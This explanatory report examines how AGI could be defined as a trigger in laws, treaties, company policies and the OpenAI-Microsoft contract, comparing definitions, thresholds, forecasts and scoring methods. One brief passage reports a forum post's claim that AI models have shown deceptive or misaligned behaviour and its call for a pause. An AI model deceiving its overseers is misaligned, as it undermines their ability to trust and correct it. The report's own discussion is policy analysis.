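# Defining artificial general intelligence as a policy trigger

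## Why would a rule wait for AGI, and what must a trigger contain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people across most or all of it. There is no agreed test for either, but people have written both into contracts, company policies, bills and draft treaties as triggers. A trigger is a provision under which a stated consequence follows once a stated condition is met. For example, once AGI exists, a developer might have to stop training its models, or a business partner might lose a licence.

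In September 2026 some people thought AGI had arrived. OpenAI introduced a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said "welcome to the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*. Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. AI researchers disagreed, according to the Free Press Journal. So far as anyone has reported, no law took effect and no contract term changed. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI trained the model on, so Huang's word was unlikely to settle the matter, but it is unclear whose would have.

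### The case for waiting

Many people think it would be a mistake to apply a rule today instead of waiting for AGI. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a 2024 plan for an international agreement, cites the sceptic Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. They point out that premature rules burden start-ups with costs that large firms can absorb, hinder openly released models, and discourage research, a loss that nobody can measure because the research never happens.

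Waiting also carries risks. The treaty's proposers note that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training. A legislature that began drafting then would finish too late. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) think being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that this kind of reasoning, pushed far enough, can justify almost any level of precaution.

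A conditional rule is meant to let people agree on policy without settling this argument. Bengio and colleagues want policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements that take effect if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. People who expect dangerous AI next year can support such a rule because they expect it to take effect soon, while people who think dangerous AI will never arrive can support it because they expect it to impose little burden beyond the testing.

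Rivals also have reason to like a conditional rule, because a company that stops alone gives up its lead to whoever continues. This is the core of what people call race dynamics, in which each rival moves faster or takes more risk than it otherwise would for fear of falling behind. A restraint that binds everyone at the same point removes much of that fear, and a government that thinks the point is far off gives up very little by signing. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a version of the treaty proposal on the forum LessWrong, also claims that signatories would then want to verify one another's compliance. A critic there asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". This is a good question, because everyone can keep racing until the condition is met, and whoever meets it first has the most to gain from denying it.

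### If-then commitments

In AI policy, a promise of this kind is usually called an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a developer names a capability in advance, promises specific protections for any model that turns out to have it, and promises to delay the model if those protections are not ready. The idea took shape in 2023, when the paper's author worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on what they called responsible scaling policies. The first companies published such policies late that year. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked all the major AI companies to make detailed if-then commitments, under independent scrutiny, as a stopgap until regulation was complete.

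By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced plans to have one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes if-then commitments as a key part of how companies address severe risks.

These commitments mostly name particular abilities, such as helping a novice build a weapon, rather than AGI. An AGI trigger has the same if-then form, but its condition is much vaguer.

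### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger, for AI or anything else, needs five parts: a property of concern, which is what the rule is really about; a measure that somebody can actually take; a threshold on that measure; an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether something has crossed the threshold; and a consequence.

Drink-driving law has all five. The property of concern is that a driver is too impaired to drive safely. Police officers cannot judge this precisely by observation, so they measure alcohol in the breath or blood, which they can do without a theory of impairment. The limit in England and Wales has long been 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while Scotland lowered its limit to 50 in 2014. An officer, rather than the driver, takes the reading with an approved machine, and a court makes the final decision. The consequence is a criminal conviction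 and a driving ban.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold more simply, as a decision rule that compares some quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. This definition covers the measure, the line and the consequence, but leaves the property of concern and the adjudicator implicit. That is fine for lead in children's products, where the US limit is 100 parts per million and a laboratory can check compliance. With AGI, much of the difficulty lies in specifying the property and deciding who judges whether a system has it.

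Even a narrow AI trigger is hard to build. The Carnegie Endowment's worked example concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons. Its condition is met if the model would give a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal test would be an experiment in which such people try, some with the model and some without, but nobody can run it. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. The consequence is more precise than the measurement. The developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must not even keep the model unless it can store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.

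AGI is harder to define than a weapon. Sarma and colleagues describe it as a family of related concepts, and a rule would take effect at different times depending on which concept it used. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A rule against dangerous misuse has to apply as soon as the capability exists. A rule about retraining workers can use changes in the labour market as its trigger, although Sarma and colleagues want the retraining programmes in place well before then.

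Two measures come up constantly, benchmarks and training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare AI systems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). The European Union's AI Act uses a figure of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training compute is a measurable proxy for the property the rule is about, and it is attractive mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Regulating capabilities would be more direct, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes, but people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

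Many rules also apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of this term either. The wording that companies adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as the industry advances.

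Making a trigger more precise can make it a worse guide to the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about red lines for AI that does AI research. One participant thought that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people fear. A blood alcohol limit has the same weakness in principle, but a long record of crashes and driving tests shows how the number relates to the danger. Nobody has such a record for AGI.

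Finally, a trigger must specify who decides whether it has been met. Under voluntary policies the company usually judges its own model, which *Taking control* (2023), an early critique of responsible scaling policies, treats as a basic defect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if a high risk estimate brings restrictions, whoever produces the estimate has an incentive to keep it low. An outside judge helps, but someone must also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. *Taking control* criticizes company policies for presuming a model safe until someone proves otherwise. Bengio and colleagues would instead require developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. If the measure is unclear enough, the choice of default may decide more cases than the threshold does.

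Huang's post seems less puzzling given this list. He named a property, but no rule had defined how to measure it, set a threshold, or made him the judge.

### Two ways to be wrong

A measure that stands in for something else will sometimes mislead. In a false alarm, the trigger takes effect although the property it is meant to detect is absent. In a missed crossing, the property is present and the trigger does not take effect. A practised drinker at 85 milligrams may drive tolerably well and still lose his licence in Cardiff. A tired nineteen-year-old at 60 may be a menace and pass the same test. Scotland's lower line would catch the teenager, and with her a number of other drivers at 60 who were perfectly fit to drive. Moving the line trades one error for the other. (The law in England and Wales covers part of the gap with a separate offence of driving while unfit through drink, which needs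 no number.)

A better measure, by contrast, can reduce both errors. Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests of AI models can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. They conclude that decisions need large safety margins for now and that better tests would permit smaller ones. Tests can also overstate a model's capability, since it may do well because it has memorised similar tasks.

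If-then commitments can allow for missed crossings by including a buffer, so that the consequence follows once tests suggest that a capability is near. A buffer deliberately accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer crossings. This partly answers the strongest complaint in *Taking control*, that waiting for a risk to materialise is useless when the risk is extinction. But the buffer works only if it is wider than the jump in capability from one model to the next.

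The probability at which a decision-maker should act depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose *p* is the probability that the property is present, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting is the better bet when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, a decision-maker should wait until the property is more likely present than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, any probability above 10 per cent is enough. So two people can accept the same test results and the same probability and still disagree about whether to act. Bengio and colleagues believe that *M* is much larger than *F*. Sarma and colleagues warn that *F* consists of diffuse, delayed losses that are easy to underweight. Neither group can reliably estimate *M* or *F*.

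This arithmetic omits the case in which everybody sees that the threshold has been crossed and nobody acts. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically in response to any single milestone. For that reason they advise against automatic "trip wires" and instead use such indicators to structure continuing assessment. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson. It imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, argues that models have now done this or nearly done it, and calls for the pause.

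Neither account tests a real trigger, since nobody had committed in advance to act when any of those lines was crossed. Some of the lines may also have been badly chosen, since a model passing a bar exam turned out not to be an emergency. Still, the history suggests that a milestone has little force without a prior commitment. In the interviews about red lines, a former researcher at a leading AI company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". People using their own discretion can judge a situation more intelligently than a fixed rule can, but they are also easier to persuade.

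### What the threshold is for

The price of each error also depends on what the trigger does, and AI rules put thresholds to three quite different uses.

Most thresholds in AI law start regulation. They work like the American rule that places a bank under heightened supervision once it has $250 billion in assets, even if it has done nothing wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this pattern as broadly established in the AI rules of advanced economies, with training compute as the usual measure. A false alarm means that a company tests and reports on a harmless model. That is a tolerable nuisance, so a fairly crude measure is good enough.

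A numerical threshold that is good enough for deciding who files a report is a weak basis for ordering a developer to stop, because mistakes do more harm. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to halt work on a model that shows worrying capabilities until adequate protections are ready. With that power, a false alarm could idle a billion-dollar project and let a rival not covered by the rule take the lead, while the consequences of missing a real crossing might be irreversible.

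Other thresholds reallocate rights or money and need not involve any public danger. When one company buys another, the buyer often agrees to pay the sellers more if revenue passes a set figure, and OpenAI and Microsoft have similarly written AGI into their agreements. One party gains if the threshold is wrongly declared met, and the other gains if it is met but not recognized. Each therefore has a reason to dispute the result, and a vague definition gives both grounds to do so.

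## What do the competing definitions of AGI say, and do they agree about today's systems?

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. As METR quotes him, he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who did not know Gubrud's paper, proposed the same phrase in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in the book, published in 2007, was different. It required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system's builders did not have in mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote,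 gives this history. Legg and Goertzel popularised a simpler description among computer scientists, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

So the early definitions already disagreed. Gubrud wanted usefulness at work, the book wanted learning, and the popular version wanted a match with people.

Many later definitions follow the same lines. They also describe different stages in the sequence Sarma and colleagues use, from capability to deployment to effects on society. Most definitions of AGI are about capability. OpenAI's is about work, which puts it somewhere between capability and deployment, and "transformative AI" is about effects on society.

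### Levels of performance and breadth

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), compares AI systems with people on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so the paper would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

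Morris and colleagues define five levels of AGI. An Emerging AGI equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An Expert AGI must reach the 90th percentile and an Exceptional AGI the 99th, while artificial superintelligence outperforms everyone. A system need not do physical work or be deployed to count as AGI, but it should be able to learn new skills and recognise when it needs help. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

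Despite the precise-looking percentiles, whether a system qualifies depends mostly on the meaning of "most". The paper gives 90 per cent of a benchmark as an example of a pass mark but does not adopt it, saying only that the share will probably be very high and below 100. Elsewhere a system qualifies by passing "the majority" of the tasks, and testers can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. A system that handles 80 per cent of the tasks would pass the majority test and fail the others, so a lawyer could cite the paper for either verdict.

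Papers also use the same label for different levels of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the median performance of today's individuals, and suggests that expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. The DeepMind scheme would call that system an Expert AGI, two levels below superintelligence. A rule triggered by "superintelligence" could therefore take effect years earlier under one definition than under the other.

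### Profiles of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace this vagueness with a score. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The abilities this covers are drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century of statistical analysis of test results. Most major intelligence tests draw on this theory.

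The score has ten parts, worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each part covers narrower abilities with sample tasks, many of them easy for people. A tester might ask what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, play several voices and ask which is angriest, or check whether the system can recall a story some time after hearing it. Scoring doesn't rely on a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and others can judge whether the grading was reasonable.

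On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 scored unevenly across abilities, earning the full 10 points each in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 for knowledge and 7 for reasoning, but only 4 for working memory, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for those two models, so using the 57 per cent to judge current AI means relying on a result for a model more than a year old.

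Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but a different set, with separate entries for attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They propose giving people and AI systems the same private tests under the same conditions, and reporting the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. Their published profiles are of hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

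The two groups disagree about whether tools count toward a system's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues regard attaching a search engine to a model with poor memory as a "capability contortion" that masks a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people will use the system as a whole. They acknowledge that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. A model that stores good notes in an external file might therefore pass a memory test under Burnell and colleagues' scheme but fail it under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

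The definitions also compare AI with different groups of people. The 2023 DeepMind paper used skilled adults, while the 2026 one, which Legg also co-wrote, uses a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks's paper uses a well-educated adult, but its list of limitations describes this person as a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the test. The choice matters a good deal for a rule. The median adult who finished secondary school cannot program, so a system needs very little programming ability to beat that person and much more to beat the median programmer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That may be too strict for law, which routinely uses sociological comparisons such as the "reasonable person", but drafters would at least have to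 name the comparison group.

### Learning something new

All of these definitions are based on how well a system performs. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks it has not seen before. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure because a developer can achieve a high score on almost any known task with enough training data, so the score may reflect the training more than the system's intelligence.

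Testers can measure this efficiency by how much experience a system needs to learn a task. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. On the levels it completed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But efficiency is a matter of degree, and Chollet's definition sets no threshold at which efficient learning becomes general intelligence, so anyone using it as a policy trigger would have to add one.

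*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes dropping the comparison with humans. It argues that human intelligence is a set of specialised abilities shaped by evolution, so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same set. It would instead measure how quickly a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks no human can do. This is a sensible research goal, but as a policy trigger it too lacks a numerical threshold, and "important" would also need to be defined.

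### Work, and the effects of work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the most quoted definition, perhaps because it sounds measurable, but its terms are ambiguous. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Whether physical work counts is also unclear, though Morris and colleagues suspect it doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the typical worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues match the definition to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, while Sarma and colleagues group it with "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys that in one version requires only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human.

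The economic value of work also changes as AI improves. If a system learns to translate documents almost for free, the price of translation collapses, and translation stops being a large part of economically valuable work. The work that remains valuable is whatever the system still cannot do. A rule that measured "most" by current wages or spending could therefore never be triggered, even as AI automated one trade after another. The charter does not address this, but drafters could avoid the problem by fixing the list of occupations and their weights at some past date, as statisticians do with price indices.

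Economic definitions also blur capability and deployment. The charter describes what systems can do, but the most obvious evidence is how much human work employers have replaced, and employers may hold back for legal or social reasons even when the technology works. For that reason, Morris and colleagues want any definition to count what a system could do, even if it hasn't been deployed. A cruder economic test, a profit figure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, fails because a product can make money without being generally intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe of the iPhone, which earns billions.

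"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what the system is like. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. A collection of narrow systems might meet this definition, while a general system might exist for years and change little. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out, a technology transforms an economy only if it keeps improving, spreads everywhere and leads to complementary inventions.

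Those steps used to be slow. According to Sarma and colleagues, American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and capable AI might speed up its own adoption. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 need not disagree. An effect-based definition is the easiest to verify, but a policy trigger based on one would take effect only after the effects had occurred.

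### Do the systems of late 2026 qualify?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against the main families of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only on a definition by task performance. The DeepMind levels, the Hendrycks profile and Chollet's learning efficiency did not support it, and he could not judge it on the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and says that others still need to repeat the exercise. His evidence is also dated, since for learning efficiency he relied on a 2025 contest in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in an earlier version of ARC-AGI.

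One organisation, the consultancy Forrester, had written down its criteria before Astra appeared. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, two analysts scored Astra against the first of four stages and called it AGI. They were pleased with its tool-building, found that its learning lasted only one session, and considered collaboration the weakest of the three.

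The table below applies the definitions to Astra and comparable systems.

| Definition | Do they qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beats an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Yes | "Many" is a low bar, and Aguilera Briones found that earlier systems already met it |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes, narrowly | Forrester's own scoring of Astra |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undetermined | The definition has no agreed task list and no agreed share of tasks |
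| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably no | A score of 100 per cent requires long-term memory, and Forrester reports that Astra's learning ends with the session |
| Above the median on ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Undetermined | Adequate tests for several faculties are missing |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Undetermined | Astra did very well on unfamiliar games, but the definition has no pass mark and games are one kind of task |
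| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undetermined | Nobody has settled how to count "most", and a need for close supervision would count against "highly autonomous" |
| Transformative AI | No | Nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has yet shown up in economic growth |

The two positive verdicts come from the least demanding definitions. Forrester's first stage requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which gives up most of what "general" was supposed to mean. Forrester did publish its criteria a year early and apply them as written, unlike Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester in turn accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he co-signed the Hendrycks definition and then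 switched to a harder list of ten requirements from a bet.

Some verdicts are undetermined because someone still has to build and run tests for the ten faculties. Others depend on what counts as "most" tasks or "most" work, and someone has to choose that number because no experiment can supply it. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* quotes an expert named Johnson, who says AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

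### Adding up uneven scores

Even people who agree on the domains, the tests and the comparison group can reach opposite verdicts, because AI systems are "jagged", meaning far better than people at some things and far worse at others. For example, a system tested in five domains, with human level set at 100 in each, might score 150, 140, 120, 80 and 40.

The average is 106, so the system passes a rule based on the average. It also passes a rule that requires human level in a majority of domains, since it reaches 100 in three of the five. It fails a rule that requires human level in four of the five domains, or in all of them. All four rules are reasonable readings of "matches people across a wide range of cognitive work".

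How the rule averages the scores also matters. If it gives no credit for scores above 100, on the ground that superhuman arithmetic does not make up for poor memory, the scores become 100, 100, 100, 80 and 40, the average drops to 84, and the system fails. If the rule instead uses the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five scores, it penalises weak domains more heavily. The system then scores about 96 and narrowly fails, and a zero in any domain would reduce its overall score to zero.

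Hendrycks and colleagues use a capped average. Each domain can contribute at most 10 points, so reaching 100 per cent requires full marks in every domain, just as it would under a rule that requires every domain. Below 100 per cent, as with any average, high scores in some domains can offset low scores in others. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no ability to form long-term memories and be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores along with the total.

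*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that adding the scores implicitly treats abilities as interchangeable, so a high score in one can hide the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that earns nine points for speed and none for memory is nine points closer to general intelligence. Under a geometric mean, GPT-5 would score zero, which seems too harsh for a system that can do so much. But if a drafter set a trigger at, say, 90 per cent on the published scale for safety, it could apply to a system that scores zero for memory and miss one that is mediocre at everything.

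Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses is partly a question of fact. People do compensate, as when a student who gets a bad mark works harder. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept failing to produce valid chess endgame positions. It had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them, but did not use it to compensate for the weakness. Later models may be better at this. An average score is a fair summary when compensation works, but otherwise the lowest score is the better guide.

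### How wording moves the forecasts

Forecasts of AGI show how much the definition matters, since forecasters have to write down what would count. The forecasts below come from three sources. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, runs two well-known questions, and the dates given here are the ones it showed in late July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and also polls "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023.

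| Question | What must be true | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a basic Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, reaches the 75th percentile in school-leavers' mathematics, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first "general AI" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, solves 90% of a set of programming problems, and answers exam questions with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average | October 2032 |
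| Forecasting Research Institute | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

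The second Metaculus question requires a minimum score in every subject and a higher average score, which is one practical answer to the aggregation problem. Both questions also require a single system to pass every test, so the forecast dates partly depend on whether anyone will run them all. Sarma and colleagues think the dates are too early because such questions need checkable criteria, which makes them easier to satisfy than what most people mean by AGI.

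Wording accounts for only part of the spread, because the rows come from different people asked in different years. The AI Impacts answers also predate most of the recent progress. That survey's two medians had moved a long way in a single year, from 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

The last two rows are easier to compare because they come from the same survey, yet their forecasts are 69 years apart. This gap is hard to explain, since an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment, but respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. It seems more likely that "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers in a way that "every task" does not. If specialists' forecasts can differ this much between two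 descriptions of nearly the same event, a legislature should not expect "AGI" to mean the same thing to everyone who votes for it.

In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, still reach very different conclusions about the timing of AGI.

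### Is there a threshold to define?

Some critics think the search for a better definition is a mistake. In a 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no level of capability brings sudden effects. However capable a model is, its effects take time because people have to build products with it, reorganise their work and learn what to trust. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, is unmistakable and changes the strategic situation the same day. On their view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives a business or a government nothing to act on.

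In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". He expected that people would not agree even on the year AGI arrived.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) collects definitions that range from flexible, reliable intelligence to outdoing the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. It argues that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about what these words mean because the words both describe things and express approval of them. Astra's reception so far suggests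 that he is right, in which case better AI will not end the argument.

AGI's gradual arrival is no objection to drawing a legal line, because law draws lines on continua all the time. A legislature sets a voting age because it needs one, even though nobody suddenly becomes wise enough to vote on an eighteenth birthday. It accepts that some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than some forty-year-olds.

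Age, however, is a single scale that everyone agrees how to read, while AGI involves several scales, and a system can be ahead on one and behind on another. The law has ways to combine unlike things. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses a fixed formula to turn several injuries into one disability percentage. A veteran with a 60 per cent disability counts as having 40 per cent of full capacity left. A second disability of 30 per cent removes 30 per cent of that remainder, which gives a total of 72 per cent, and the department rounds it to 70. Doctors don't believe that knee and ear injuries combine in exactly this way, but the formula works because the rules specify it in advance and an official applies it. A legislature could likewise define AGI using a list of domains, a comparison group and some arithmetic, and the definition would work in law whether or not scientists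 accepted it.

This answers the complaint that AGI is too vague to put into a rule, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint, that nobody could tell from the line what to do. The veterans' percentages are at least meant to measure something definite, the average loss of earning capacity, and the payments follow from it. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure and AI that can carry out AI research without people. If a rule is really meant to address one of these, even a perfectly clear definition of AGI could trigger it years too late or too early.

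## What happened when contracts and a company charter used AGI as a trigger?

The best-known AGI trigger was a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Billions of dollars came to depend on it, but it never took effect. The two companies rewrote it and, according to OpenAI, finally got rid of it.

### A licence that stopped short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI, a nonprofit with a new profit-making arm, needed a great deal of money for computing but did not want an investor to control whatever it eventually built. When it announced the deal, it therefore offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). The restriction was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report.

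The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as a court exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, so it had the same problems with how to count "most". In the public announcement, however, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert, like a tool with the combined skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could do most paid work better than people do without meeting that description. If the companies had gone to court over the definition, Microsoft's lawyers could have used the announcement to argue for the stricter standard.

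Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's description of its structure, under which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences do not cover such a system. VentureBeat pointed out that this left the decision to six people. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration because it could keep its most valuable system for itself. Each year of delay gave Microsoft another year of new models. The exclusion applied only to the AGI system, so Microsoft would have kept the older models after a declaration.

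The clause may not have seemed very important in 2019. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", which meant it could refuse a licence without invoking AGI. The clause became more important as Microsoft increased its investment to about $13 billion and built its own products on OpenAI's models.

### A hundred billion dollars

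In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a profit-based definition of AGI, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* quotes this report (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as an addition to the test of outperforming people at work, so a system may have had to pass both.

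This condition makes sense as a commercial term, though it is a silly description of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns. Once it could pay them everything it owed, they would have much less to lose if it declared AGI and withdrew the technology. The condition protected them from an early declaration. It also meant OpenAI would have to wait a long time before it could withdraw the technology, because the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

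The profit test was also less precise than it looks, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which is a forecast. OpenAI could have claimed that a new model would eventually earn $100 billion, Microsoft could have disagreed, and an audit of past earnings could not have settled the dispute.

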